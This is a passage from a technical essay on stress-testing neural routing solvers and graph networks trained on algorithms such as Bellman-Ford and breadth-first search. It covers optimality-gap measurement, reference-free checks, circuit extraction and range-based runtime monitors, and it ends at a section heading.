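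Their results also show why combined tests are necessary, since the effect of changing layout and size together can't be worked out from separate tests. For the original LEHD, clustering the cities raises the gap at 100 cities from 0.57% to 1.49%, and keeping the uniform layout but going to 500 cities raises it to 1.62%. Adding the two increases would give a gap of about 2.5% on clustered 500-city maps, but the measured gap is 5.4%. AM shows the opposite pattern, because clustering raises the gap so much at 100 cities (to 41%) that the larger size adds less than expected.

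### Paying for reference answers

Good reference routes become slow to compute at the sizes where a stress test matters most. In tests by Luo and colleagues, Concorde took 7.8 hours to solve 128 problems of 1,000 cities, while LEHD produced its tours in 1.6 minutes. The times aren't strictly comparable, because Concorde ran on a CPU and LEHD on a GPU. According to Joshi and colleagues, the largest problem Concorde had solved by 2021 had 109,399 cities and took seven and a half months.

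A heuristic with a time limit is cheaper, but its route may not be optimal. If that route is itself a fraction r longer than the optimum, and the model's route is a fraction g longer than the reference, then

true gap = (1 + g)(1 + r) − 1

so a measured gap of 5% against a reference that is 3% too long is really about 8.2%. The missing 3% would matter less if it were the same at every size, but heuristics also tend to get worse as problems grow. On one kind of vehicle routing problem with 1,000 nodes, Scale-Net's routes were 9.4% shorter than those of the reference solver. The reference routes must therefore have been at least 10.4% longer than the best possible.

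A weak reference can even change the apparent direction of a trend. Luo and colleagues measured LEHD's vehicle routing gaps against the heuristic LKH3 and got 3.6%, 3.3%, 3.2% and 4.9% at 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 customers, so the model appeared to improve up to 500. In the same tests, another heuristic, HGS, found shorter routes than LKH3, and its advantage grew with size. LEHD's gaps against HGS are about 4.2%, 4.5%, 5.1% and 7.2%, rising with each increase in size. Askari and colleagues also measured against HGS, but found that the gap dipped at medium sizes. They used different test problems, and their HGS runs may have been shorter, so it is unclear whether LEHD really improves at those sizes.

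### Checks that need no reference answer

Every optimal tour has certain geometric properties, so a tour that lacks one of them can't be optimal. The best known property concerns the *convex hull*, the outline a rubber band would form if stretched around all the cities. An optimal tour visits the cities on this outline in their order around it, although it may visit inner cities in between.

The proof has two steps. First, an optimal tour never crosses itself. Suppose a tour goes straight from a to b and later straight from c to d, and these two lines cross at a point X. We can replace them with lines from a to c and from b to d, and travel the part of the tour between b and c in reverse. The result is still a single tour. Going straight from a to c is shorter than going through X, as is going straight from b to d, so

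ac + bd < (aX + Xc) + (bX + Xd) = ab + cd

and the new tour is shorter than the supposedly optimal one. Second, suppose that a tour visits the hull cities out of order. Then at some point it travels from a hull city p to another hull city q, passing no hull city on the way, although p and q aren't neighbours on the outline. This part of the tour cuts the area inside the hull in two, with at least one hull city on each side. The rest of the tour has to visit both sides, which it can only do by crossing the path from p to q. A tour that crosses itself isn't optimal, as the first step showed.

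Askari and colleagues counted both kinds of fault. These are their results for uniform 500-city maps:

| | LEHD | AM | POMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality gap | 1.6% | 21.0% | 34.0% |
| Tours that break the hull order | 15.3% | 1.0% | 16.3% |
| Crossings per tour | 0.75 | 4.75 | 50.4 |

The hull check is badly misleading here. It ranks AM as the best of the three models and LEHD as nearly as bad as POMO, probably because it considers only a few cities. Most of 500 random cities are well inside the hull, and AM can visit them in a very wasteful order without breaking the rule, while LEHD breaks it by visiting one outer city slightly late. Counting crossings ranks the models correctly on these maps, but it doesn't provide a threshold that works on other maps. LEHD makes 3.9 crossings per tour on clustered maps, where its gap is 5.4%, and AM makes only 3.0 on expansion maps, where its gap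 is 18.3%.

The *Purity Law* of Liu, Li and colleagues covers the whole tour. For each pair of consecutive cities, draw the circle that has the line between them as its diameter, and count the other cities inside. In good tours the count is nearly always zero. There is a simple reason to expect this, since visiting a city inside the circle on the way would add at most 41% to the length of that line, so skipping it and coming back later is rarely worthwhile. Liu and colleagues computed near-optimal tours for 84 types of map with 20 to 1,000 cities, and found that the share of lines with k cities in their circle closely follows

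y(k) = 0.92 × e^(−2.63k)

which means that about 92% of circles are empty, 7% contain one city and 0.5% contain two. The figures hardly change with size above 300 cities. This stability makes the law attractive as a check, because we know roughly what a good 1,000-city tour should look like without having to find one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Purity Law for Neural Routing Problem Solvers with Enhanced Generalizability*, later extended it to other routing problems.

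However, they used the law to train better solvers and did not test whether it could warn of failure. Their measurements of INViT suggest that it would give only a rough warning. The table gives INViT's gap, averaged over four layouts, and the average number of cities in the non-empty circles. In near-optimal tours, the average number of cities stays around 1.15.

| Cities | Average gap | Cities per non-empty circle |
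|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9% | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 1.81 |
| 5,000 | 10.0% | 2.52 |
| 10,000 | 9.3% | 4.28 |

The count rises as the solver moves away from its training size, which is encouraging, but between 5,000 and 10,000 cities it rises sharply while the gap falls slightly. Training with the law also reduced the gap at 10,000 cities while increasing the count to 4.86. The share of empty circles is even less informative, since the paper's averages imply that it stayed between about 87% and 89% at all four sizes. The paper lists 43% for 5,000 cities, but this looks like an error.

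### Comparing models with each other

Another way to test a model without reference answers is to run several models on the same problems and see whether they agree. In routing, comparing tour lengths makes more sense than comparing individual moves, because two quite different tours can be equally good. No tour is shorter than the optimum, so if one model's tour is 30% longer than another's, the longer tour has an optimality gap of at least 30%.

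The average gaps that Askari and colleagues report for uniform 500-city maps show how well this works. POMO's tours are about 32% longer than LEHD's, and AM's are about 19% longer. A tester without Concorde could therefore have established that POMO's gap was at least 32% (it was 34%) and that AM's was at least 19% (it was 21%). But the method can't measure the gap of the best model in the group, so the tester would not have noticed if LEHD's tours had also been 15% too long.

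A model can also be checked against itself by rotating the map. Rotation doesn't change the best tour, so a sound model should produce tours of about the same length at every angle. Askari and colleagues rotated each map to six angles and measured the difference between the largest and smallest gap. For POMO on uniform maps, the average difference grew from 1.7 percentage points at 100 cities to 12.6 at 500, in line with its collapse. For AM it hardly changed, from 4.8 points to 5.3, while the gap itself grew from 4% to 21%. Comparing angles doesn't reveal this growth because AM's tours are too long at all of them.

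### Failures that no test problem provokes

A stress test can only find failures on the kinds of problem it contains. *MixRoute* (2026) tests 12 kinds of distribution shift across more than fifty sets of problems, but every problem has size 100, so its benchmark can't show whether a solver fails on larger ones. The solver it evaluates uses POMO's network, which in its original form has a gap that rises from under 1% at 100 cities to 34% at 500. Similarly, one standard benchmark for graph algorithms contains no graphs that are both deep and dense.

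Testing on more problems of the same kind doesn't help. The tester has to think of the right kind, which may be one that nobody would consider harder. On implosion maps with 500 cities, AM's gap of 34% looks bad but not disastrous next to its other results. Askari and colleagues then rotated these maps, which leaves the number of cities, the distances and the best tour unchanged. The difference between AM's best and worst angle averaged 194 percentage points, so at the worst angle its tours were nearly three times as long as necessary. The seven-layout comparison had missed this failure because it used each map at only one angle.

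## Checking whether a graph network has learned the algorithm

A short proof shows that Bellman-Ford works on graphs of every size, so we don't need to test it on ever larger ones. Trained networks usually have no such proof. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2021) uses sorting as an example. We can show that a network sorts certain lists, including some longer than those in training, but this doesn't guarantee that it will sort lists of every length, or even all lists of one length. If we could read a network's weights and find Bellman-Ford in them, the proof would cover the network too. Networks trained on textbook algorithms are a good place to try this, because we know which algorithm to look for.

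### Straight lines outside the data

The small networks inside a graph network are often *ReLU networks*, which combine weighted sums with the function max(0, x) and so can only compute functions made of straight pieces joined at bends. Training puts the bends where there is data, and past the last bend the output continues in a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that in very wide two-layer networks, the slope approaches a constant along every direction away from the origin. In the paper's experiments with ordinary networks, the outputs were almost perfectly straight immediately outside the training range.

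Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, give the example of a network trained on x² between −3 and 3. The slope at the upper edge is about 6, so the network continues along the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 it gives 27 when the answer is 36, and at x = 30 it gives 171 when the answer is 900. They also note that networks that rescale their internal values, or that output probabilities, often drift towards a constant instead, which is harder to notice than an output that keeps growing.

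A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate if the thing it has to learn is itself linear and the training data are varied enough. Xu and colleagues think this is why some graph networks do well on larger graphs: their architecture already contains the part of the algorithm that isn't linear. Bellman-Ford and a suitable network layer can be written side by side, with MLP standing for a small ReLU network and each node counting as its own neighbour at distance zero:

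Bellman-Ford: new d(u) = min over neighbours v of [ d(v) + w(v,u) ]

Network: new h(u) = min over neighbours v of MLP( h(u), h(v), w(v,u) )

| Bellman-Ford | Network layer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's distance d(v) | Neighbour's vector h(v) | Previous layer |
| Edge length w(v,u) | Edge length w(v,u) | Input |
| Adding the two | MLP | Training |
| Minimum over neighbours | Minimum over neighbours | Architecture |

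The network then only has to learn to add two numbers, which is linear. Learning is much harder for a layer that sums its messages. Suppose a node can be reached through two neighbours, by routes of length 3 and 5. The answer is 3, but the node receives only the sum of the two messages. Each neighbour can send e^(−10 × length), so that the shortest route dominates the sum, and the node can then take a logarithm. Both functions are curved, so a ReLU network can approximate them only over the range of distances in its training data.

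In experiments with new graph sizes, shapes and edge lengths, networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated well on shortest paths, but networks that used sums did not. We can therefore check a network's design in a minute, without training it. If the design lacks an operation that the algorithm needs, we should expect the network to extrapolate poorly. But having the operation doesn't guarantee success. Xu and colleagues proved their account only for a simpler task, finding the largest degree in a graph. On shortest paths, even networks with a built-in minimum made larger errors when they had trained on very sparse or very dense graphs.

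### Good on small graphs, bad on large ones

In *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021) trace solutions that work only on small graphs to the information each node receives about its surroundings, which they call its *d-pattern*, where d is the number of message-passing rounds. If all nodes start with the same features, a node's 1-pattern is its degree, and its 2-pattern adds the degrees of its neighbours. A network with d rounds must give the same output for any two nodes with the same d-pattern, but with two extra layers, its weights can be set to produce any output for each pattern independently. So if large graphs contain patterns that small ones lack, some set of weights is perfect on the small graphs and arbitrarily wrong on the large ones.

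Counting the edges of a graph shows how easily this happens. Suppose every node in the training graphs has degree 4, so there are twice as many edges as nodes. A simple network that sums a + b × degree over all the nodes fits this data whenever a + 4b = 2. The only solution that works on every graph is a = 0 and b = ½, because summing the degrees counts each edge twice. With a = 2 and b = 0, the network counts the nodes and doubles the result, so on graphs of degree 8 it finds half the edges. Training from random weights will stop somewhere on the line a + 4b = 2, but almost certainly not at the right point. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a one-layer network trained on insufficiently varied graphs learns a wrong solution with probability 1, and that the usual penalties on large weights don't generally fix this.

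They also tested what networks learn in practice. To be sure that a perfect solution existed, they labelled random graphs with the outputs of one network and trained another of the same design to match them. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, and each pair of nodes was joined with probability 0.3. Error on new graphs of this kind was effectively zero. It grew as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes, but much less when they lowered the edge probability to keep the average degree constant. On 100-node graphs, the error was smallest at an edge probability of 0.15, which gives an average degree of about 15, close to the training average of about 13.

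Somebody with a set of target graphs can compare the patterns in them with those in the training data without knowing any correct answers, but the comparison is only a rough guide. On seven real datasets, Yehudai and colleagues measured how much the patterns in small and large graphs differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A set of social networks from Twitch scored 1, and accuracy was 9.2 percentage points lower on the large graphs. A set of molecules scored only 0.16, but accuracy was 9.6 points lower. For proteins, the score was 0.48 and accuracy didn't fall. The theorems don't cover graphs with edge lengths, so they don't directly apply to Bellman-Ford.

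### A guarantee for shortest paths

In the edge-counting example, adding one training graph with a different degree would have ruled out every wrong solution. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea, using a few tiny training graphs that only Bellman-Ford can fit if the network has no more parameters than it needs. The simplest network in the paper has five parameters, and accurate answers on eight graphs of one or two edges are enough to determine its behaviour on every graph.

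For larger networks, they add a penalty on the number of parameters in use:

loss = average error on the training graphs + η × number of non-zero parameters

The proof concerns a network of L layers that is meant to carry out K rounds of Bellman-Ford. Each layer takes a minimum over neighbours and contains small ReLU networks of m layers.

1. The network can carry out the K rounds exactly with mL + mK + K non-zero parameters. With two of everything, this is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10.
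2. The chosen graphs make it impossible to be accurate with fewer. For instance, a graph with a single edge of length 1 requires at least one non-zero parameter in every layer that updates the nodes.
3. A network close to the minimum loss must therefore use exactly this number, in an arrangement so tight that each layer reduces to taking a minimum over neighbours and multiplying by constants.
4. Training paths with various edge lengths force those constants close to the values that reproduce Bellman-Ford.

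If M is the total number of reachable nodes in the training graphs and the loss is within ε of its minimum, then for every node of every graph

(1 − Mε) × true distance ≤ output ≤ (1 + Mε) × true distance

where the true distance is the one Bellman-Ford gives after K rounds. With M = 50 and ε = 0.0001, for example, no output is off by more than 0.5%. (The penalty η must also be larger than ε and below a set limit.) Someone can check the condition using only the weights and the training graphs, so this is an advance forecast in the strict sense, and one with a proof.

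The guarantee requires non-negative edge lengths, and extra training graphs weaken it because they increase M. It doesn't ensure that training will get close enough to the minimum. Gradient descent can't directly minimise a count of non-zero parameters, so Nerem and colleagues penalised the total size of the parameters instead, then confirmed that their two-layer network met the condition.

A bigger limitation is depth. "Any graph" means any number of nodes and any degree, but the network still runs for only K rounds. To find longer paths, the user has to run the network repeatedly on its own output, and the errors can compound. If each pass is accurate to 0.1%, the distances could be off by as much as 65% after 500 passes. Nerem and colleagues tried three passes on random graphs with an average degree of 5. The table gives their test error, which is based on the relative error of each distance.

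| Network and number of passes | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, one pass | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| No penalty, three passes | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
| With penalty, one pass | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| With penalty, three passes | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

The network with the penalty does well throughout. Without the penalty, the network's single-pass error hardly changes between 100 and 1,000 nodes, but the error becomes three to five times larger after three passes. A stress test that only added nodes would not have revealed this network's main weakness.

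### Guarantees for other algorithms

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, extend this kind of guarantee to minimum spanning trees and to dynamic programming, including the knapsack problem. Their argument doesn't require the network to have the same parts as the algorithm. Suppose that every possible graph x is close to some training graph t, under a suitable measure of distance between graphs. Then

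error at x ≤ change in the network from x to t + error at t + change in the algorithm's answer from t to x

The middle term is small if training went well. The other two are small if neither the network's output nor the algorithm's answer changes quickly between nearby graphs, and a penalty during training keeps the network's output from changing quickly. It is hard to find a finite set of training graphs such that every graph, whatever its size, is close to one in the set, and the set may have to be very large. Wittig and colleagues also prove that standard message passing can't learn some tasks, however much data it gets.

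Another approach is to design the network so that people can check it case by case. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) describes a network in which each node is always in one of a few fixed states and receives a message from one neighbour at a time. If there are five states and the message depends only on the sender's state, there are at most 25 combinations of a node's state and the sender's that can determine the node's next state. Someone can compare all of them with the algorithm, along with the rules for choosing the neighbour, which are also finite. A larger graph only repeats the same cases, so the check applies to graphs of any size. After training on graphs of at most 16 nodes, the network got perfect scores on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes.

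This proof works partly because the network has less to learn. It trains on hints, and the true algorithm determines how many steps it runs. The learned part only selects when to increase, move or add distances. The distances themselves never pass through it, and ordinary arithmetic updates them.

### Reading the weights of a trained network

Most networks don't come in such a convenient form, so researchers have to find the algorithm among thousands of weights. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) look for a *circuit*, a small set of connections between neurons that carries out the algorithm. They trained Nerem and colleagues' two-layer design on graphs with at most 6 nodes. The 300 test graphs had up to 200 nodes, but they scored only the nodes within two steps of the source, so the test covers much larger and denser graphs but not deeper ones.

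Ablation would be the obvious way to measure each connection's importance, but it takes a separate run for each of the network's 18,240 connections. MINAR instead estimates the effects of all these removals together. It runs the network on a normal graph and on a corrupted copy, in which every edge length is zero and the starting values of the source and the other nodes are swapped. The score for a connection from neuron i to neuron j is then

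score = | average of (change in i's activity × sensitivity of the output to j) |

with the average taken over all nodes and graphs. This is accurate for small changes and approximate for large ones, so one version of the method averages the sensitivity over 20 steps between the two graphs. To assemble the circuit, MINAR takes the highest-scoring connection, adds the best complete path from input to output that contains it, and repeats. This ensures that the circuit can run as a network by itself.

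The result was a circuit with 10 parameters, the same number as in Nerem and colleagues' proof. By itself it had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. When He and colleagues removed it, the loss rose above 21,000. Four more training runs gave circuits that worked the same way but used different neurons. The sparsity penalty had already shrunk the other weights, so ranking the connections by weight size found the same 10, and the more elaborate scores weren't needed here.

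These tests show that the circuit accounts for the network's behaviour on those graphs. Trusting it on larger graphs requires reading the 10 weights and confirming that they add edge lengths to distances in the right proportions. A faithful circuit reproduces a network's mistakes as well as its correct outputs, so the same method can find one in a network that fails. He and colleagues also applied the method to a denser network trained on seven algorithms, which got 71% of depth-first search outputs right on 16-node graphs and 36% on 80-node ones.

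The lack of a small circuit is also not a sign of failure. The full network already did well on the larger graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, when the smallest circuit He and colleagues extracted had 73 connections. The smallest circuit shrank to 31 connections after 2,000 passes and 10 after about 3,000, with almost no change in test loss. Requiring a 10-connection circuit after 1,000 passes would have meant rejecting a network that worked.

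In an earlier version of the experiment, nodes weren't their own neighbours, so the network had to learn to compare a node's current distance with its neighbours' best offer. Its weights came close to the identity

min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b)

which holds for numbers of any size. This is a good example of what reading weights can add, since a table of test scores can't distinguish this formula from a close imitation that works only up to some distance.

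### A shortcut that the larger graphs missed

He and colleagues then trained a network on Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search together. It classified every node in the larger test graphs correctly as reachable or unreachable, which would normally count as strong evidence that it had learned both algorithms. But its circuit, with 11 connections, was almost identical to the one for Bellman-Ford. The network had no separate search. It computed

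reachability score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 × internal distance

and called a node reachable if the score was positive. This works because unreachable nodes start with a distance of 1,000, which stands for infinity, while the reachable nodes in the tests were much closer.

The formula's score changes sign at an internal distance of about 9, which implies that the network would classify any node beyond that as unreachable, even if a path leads to it. A simple test would be to multiply all edge lengths by a large enough factor, since this doesn't affect reachability. The network might not fail this way, because the circuit alone got 98.3% of nodes right and the full network got all of them, so something outside the circuit's 11 connections was correcting the rest. Even so, this is the clearest case in which looking inside a graph network revealed a problem that tests on larger graphs had missed. The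 test was also easier than it looks, since calling every node reachable would have scored 82%.

### Answers that arrive too early

Comparing when a network and the algorithm reach their answers can also reveal that the network is doing something else. Insertion sort takes the numbers in a list one at a time and moves each left until it is in place. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* trained a standard network with hints on lists of 16 numbers. The network has a component that turns its final vectors into a sorted order. For 64 lists, the study applied this component to the vectors from earlier steps.

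| Step | Lists already in order, network | Lists already in order, insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 |
| 14 | – | 5 |
| 15 | – | 64 |

Half of the answers were available ten steps before insertion sort finished any list. The network also predicted the hints poorly throughout, so it wasn't following insertion sort. According to the study, the early answers don't show which method the network uses instead, and the component was reading vectors from steps at which it doesn't normally operate.

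Early answers also don't show that the network will fail on longer lists. The network connects every number to every other, so it could sort correctly by having each number find the largest number smaller than itself, which takes one round at any length. A network that had learned this method would look just as suspicious in the table. Early answers therefore rule out using insertion sort's proof to justify trusting the network, but predicting failure requires some evidence that the method it learned instead is wrong.

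The study's own design, which, like Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's, uses fixed states, sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers after training on lists of 16. But it needed a lot of help, since the design supplies the result of each comparison and training includes a separate signal for when to move on to the next number. Without that signal, the network couldn't sort even lists of 16 numbers.

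### Does only exact computation generalize?

Rocha and colleagues make the much stronger claim that a model generalizes beyond its training distribution only if its computation is "structurally equivalent" to the process behind the data. This means that the computation's parts and operations correspond to those of the process and preserve the process's relations on every allowed input. Computing x² on an ordinary computer qualifies despite its rounding errors, because they come from the number system. A piecewise linear fit to x² doesn't qualify, however closely it matches the data.

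Exact computation is sufficient, since a network that computes the right function everywhere makes no errors. Rocha and colleagues' best illustration is the function |x|, which consists of two straight pieces. A ReLU network can represent it exactly, and if the training range includes the bend, the network continues the function beyond that range with essentially no error. The training data must include every bend, so a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth won't produce the other 47.

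The claim that exactness is necessary matters more for our question because, if true, it would let us reject any model whose computation is approximate. It is false in the ordinary sense of "generalize". Nerem and colleagues' guarantee covers networks whose weights are slightly off, and still limits the error on graphs with any number of nodes. Wittig and colleagues' guarantee doesn't require matching parts. The routing model LEHD doesn't compute optimal tours exactly, yet its gap was about 3% at 1,000 cities after training on at most 100. Rocha and colleagues themselves give the counterexample of GraIL, a network that scores possible facts about pairs of entities. It works on new graphs although its scores come from a fitted approximation.

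They could reply that Nerem and colleagues' networks have the right structure with slightly wrong numbers. But these errors come from training rather than rounding, so the definition doesn't allow for them. They could also say that under Wittig and colleagues' conditions every graph is close to a training graph, so none is outside the training region. The claim would then depend on how we measure distance between graphs, and if the measure put very large graphs close to small ones, we would learn little about size from the claim.

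Rocha and colleagues say that to refute their claim, a continuous system would have to match the right answers exactly, without degrading, on a shift chosen by an adversary. A model that stays within 3% of the right answers would not refute it, however large the problems it handled. By that standard, their claim amounts to the statement that only exact computation generalizes exactly, which is close to true by definition.

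Their rule about where errors come from is more useful. Under this rule, a quantity inherits the weaknesses of only the fitted components used to compute it. In Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's design, distances bypass the fitted components, so they can grow safely. In He and colleagues' two-task network, reachability depends on a learned distance, so it inherits any problems with large distances. We can often work out which weaknesses a quantity will inherit from the design or the circuit before running any tests.

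The rule also helps to set a tolerance when a computation has many steps, since the errors of the fitted steps can add up. A user who can accept a final error of 5% can use a network whose passes are accurate to 5% on a wide, shallow graph that needs only one pass. If the graph needs 500 passes, each pass must be accurate to about 0.01% to guarantee the same final accuracy.

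## Checking whether internal values leave the range seen in training

Training adjusts a network's fitted components only over the values that occur in the training data. A simple check is therefore whether target problems push any internal value outside that range. This *range audit* requires no correct answers, because it only compares the network's internal values with values recorded earlier. It can run on a whole set of target problems in advance, or as a runtime alarm while the network solves one of them.

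### How a range audit works

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a tutorial, describes a basic version called a box monitor. Somebody runs the trained network on its training data and records the smallest and largest value of each neuron in a chosen layer. Each neuron then has an allowed interval

[ smallest value − δ , largest value + δ ]

where δ is a small margin. If a new input puts any neuron outside its interval, the monitor raises an alarm.

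The weakness of this method is that it treats each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons are either both near 1 or both near 9 on every training input. The monitor allows each neuron any value from 1 to 9, so it accepts an input that puts one at 1 and the other at 9, a combination that never occurred in training. One remedy is to cluster the training data and give each cluster its own intervals.

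*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) cuts off the most extreme values at both ends of each neuron's range and counts how many neurons fall outside the remaining interval. If the cut is 1% at each end, an ordinary input will put about 20 of every 1,000 neurons outside their intervals, so only a count well above 20 is suspicious. On 12 datasets of tabular records, this count detected unusual records with an average AUROC of at least 0.79. The best of 18 other methods scored 0.76 and took about 100 times as long. The method is fast because the network already computes the neuron values. The experiments tested unusual kinds of input but not larger problems.

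### Large distances in Bellman-Ford

Mirjanić and colleagues provide a good example of failure outside the training range. They trained a very simple graph network to imitate Bellman-Ford on random graphs in which each pair of nodes was joined with probability 0.5 and edge lengths were between 0 and 1. It got 93% of predecessors right on new graphs of this kind, but only 87% when they lowered the edge probability to 0.25.

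Removing edges leaves each node with fewer neighbours, makes the algorithm run for more rounds and increases the distances, and any of these could have caused the drop. To find out, they multiplied all the edge lengths in the sparser graphs by a factor below 1, which changes only the size of the distances. Accuracy returned to its earlier level, so the network's problem was with the size of the distances. (The paper says that the average distance rose from 0.15 to 1.1. This seems too much, since halving the number of edges should only roughly double the distances, but the rescaling result doesn't depend on these figures.)

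They then grouped the network's choices by its predicted distance for each node. Errors became steadily more common between 0.75 and 1.5, and above 1.5 every choice was wrong. We would need to run Bellman-Ford to get the true distances, but the network outputs its predicted distances as it runs. A user with a new graph could therefore discard the predecessor the network chose for any node with a predicted distance above 1.5, and use an ordinary program for those nodes.

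The alarm's 1.5 cutoff came from test graphs with known answers, so anyone using a different network would have to find a new cutoff or base one on the distances in training. The alarm also relies on a number that the failing network computes, so it would not go off if the network predicted a distance of 0.7 for a node that was really at 2. The packing network in *KNARsack* made errors in this direction.

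Some errors come instead from close comparisons, which a range audit can't detect. In one example from the paper, a stronger network had every discovered node right until the last round, then changed three predecessors to wrong ones. Each time, it was choosing between two routes with nearly equal predicted lengths, such as 1.69 and 1.60.

### Two repairs with mixed results

Mirjanić and colleagues proposed one repair for each problem. For large values, they used *decay*, which multiplies every node's vector by 0.9 after each round to keep the numbers small. For close comparisons, they replaced the maximum over messages with a *softmax*, a weighted sum in which message mⱼ has a weight proportional to

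e^(mⱼ / T)

With T = 0.01, if one of two messages is larger by 0.05, it gets over 99% of the weight, so the result is nearly the same as a maximum. If the difference is only 0.01, the weights are 73% and 27%, and training adjusts the network through both messages. A maximum would pass the training signal only to the larger message, even if the network had picked the wrong one.

Softmax raised the simple network's accuracy on the sparser graphs to 96.5%. Decay made the predicted distance a more precise warning of errors, since almost all predecessors were right when the distance was below 1 and almost all were wrong when it was above 1.2. Softmax produced no such clear division, so decay better showed which answers to trust, even though softmax gave the most accurate ones.

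The results were less consistent on the 30 algorithms of the CLRS benchmark, which they tested with Triplet-GMPNN, a much stronger network.

| | No change | Softmax | Decay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms on which it scored best | 11 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Algorithms on which it beat no change | – | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| Bellman-Ford | 98.7% | 98.8% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Floyd-Warshall (all shortest paths) | 8.6% | 25.8% | 18.9% | 32.5% |
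| Insertion sort | 69.4% | 61.2% | 54.8% | 61.7% |

The paper says that its changes improve most algorithms. This is true only if we pick the best of the three variants for each algorithm after seeing the results, since no single variant improved more than half of the algorithms.

The Bellman-Ford score for decay averages five runs, with a standard deviation of 31.5 points. Four runs at about 98.6% and one at about 28% would produce these figures, so decay probably ruined one run and hardly affected the others. A separate three-run test with the same amount of decay had a score of 98.8%.

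### Unusual values and wrong answers

The relationship between large distances and errors did not hold for Triplet-GMPNN. It got over 97% of Bellman-Ford predecessors right and handled large distances correctly without either repair. An alarm set at 1.5 would mostly have flagged correct answers. Some networks can therefore handle values outside the training range correctly, even though the training data give no direct evidence of how they will behave there.

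Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue more generally that we should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches rather than by how well it recognises unusual inputs. In their experiments on standard datasets, ranking monitors by how well they recognised unusual inputs didn't identify the ones that were best at catching errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) builds this distinction into a system for camera-guided landing. One monitor checks the operating conditions, another checks whether properties such as brightness are within their training range, and a box monitor on the network's internal features is meant to detect inputs that the model can't handle. But the box monitor only measures how unusual the features are, so it also needs testing against actual errors.

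Recurrent language models, which compress all earlier text into a state of fixed size, show why the cutoff has to come from the model's own training. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) studied Mamba-2, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). By position 8,192, the spread of the numbers in its state had almost doubled and its predictions had worsened. They then briefly trained the model further, starting it from states left over from other texts. The retrained model's state was larger than the original's at almost every position, yet it worked well on long texts. The important difference was that the original model's state changed after the training length, so a fixed limit on size would have flagged the wrong model.

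In routing, some internal values have to change with the number of cities. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Generalization of Neural Vehicle Routing Problem Solvers*, show this for the *entropy* of attention, which measures how evenly a city spreads its attention over the others. If attention scores over n cities differ by at most d, then

entropy ≥ ln n − d

and the entropy can never exceed ln n. With d = 2, the entropy at 100 cities is at most 4.6, while at 1,000 cities it is at least 4.9. Every such network would be outside its training range on every 1,000-city map, regardless of how good its routes were. An audit of entropy would then tell us nothing that the number of cities doesn't.

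Xiao and colleagues compensate by multiplying the scores by ln n / ln(training size), which is 1.5 for a model trained on 100 cities and used on 1,000. In *From Comparison to Selection*, Lassoued, Tertia and colleagues (2026) tested this scaling on the attention model AM with the vehicle capacity fixed. It reduced the gap by 1.41 percentage points for a model trained on 20 customers and used on 100.

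Lassoued and colleagues also identify a change that a range audit would miss. The average city vector in AM's decoder varies less between maps as the number of cities grows, so it contains less information about the particular map. If the vectors varied independently, going from 20 customers in training to 100 in testing would cut this variation by more than half. The values would move towards the middle of their training range, so the audit would not flag them. When a policy trained on 100 customers is tested on 20, the averages vary more than in training. In that case, replacing the plain average with a learned one gave the largest improvement of any change tested, about 0.9 points.

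### Premature floods in breadth-first search

*Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* examines a failure outside the training range in much more detail. In its main experiments, a network runs breadth-first search. Each node has a hidden state of 128 numbers, which the network updates at every step from the average of its neighbours' states, the current marks showing which nodes have been reached, and two inputs. One input indicates whether the node is the source, and the other is the node's degree divided by 8. Breadth-first search doesn't need the degree, but graph networks commonly take it as an input.

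The 6,000 training graphs had 4 to 16 nodes. In 99% of them, every node was within five steps of the source, and no graph had a node more than eight steps away. The search reached only 156 of the 61,200 training nodes after the fifth step, so training contained very little about what to do after that.

The hardest test graphs were deep and dense. Each was a chain of 64 groups of 16 nodes, with an edge between every pair of nodes in a group and two edges connecting each group to the next. The search took 77 steps on average. Of 23 training runs that differed only in seed, 17 were perfect on these graphs and on chains half as long. The other six failed, although they reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs.

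All six models failed in the same way. The search was exact at first, then the network marked nodes as reached long before the search could have got to them, which the study calls a *premature flood*. The model from seed 13 was exact until step 16 and had marked every node by step 17. Across the six models, between 22% and 92% of nodes were marked early and none were marked late. Checking only the final set of reached nodes would have missed this, because every node ends up reached either way. The mistakes do affect the predecessors, which depend on when the search reached each node.

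Depth alone doesn't cause the flood. All 23 models were perfect on mazes that took about 400 search steps. The failing models were also exact on chains of 64 smaller groups, with an average degree of 4 or 7.5, and flooded only when the groups had 16 nodes.

### Resetting the state and fixing the degree

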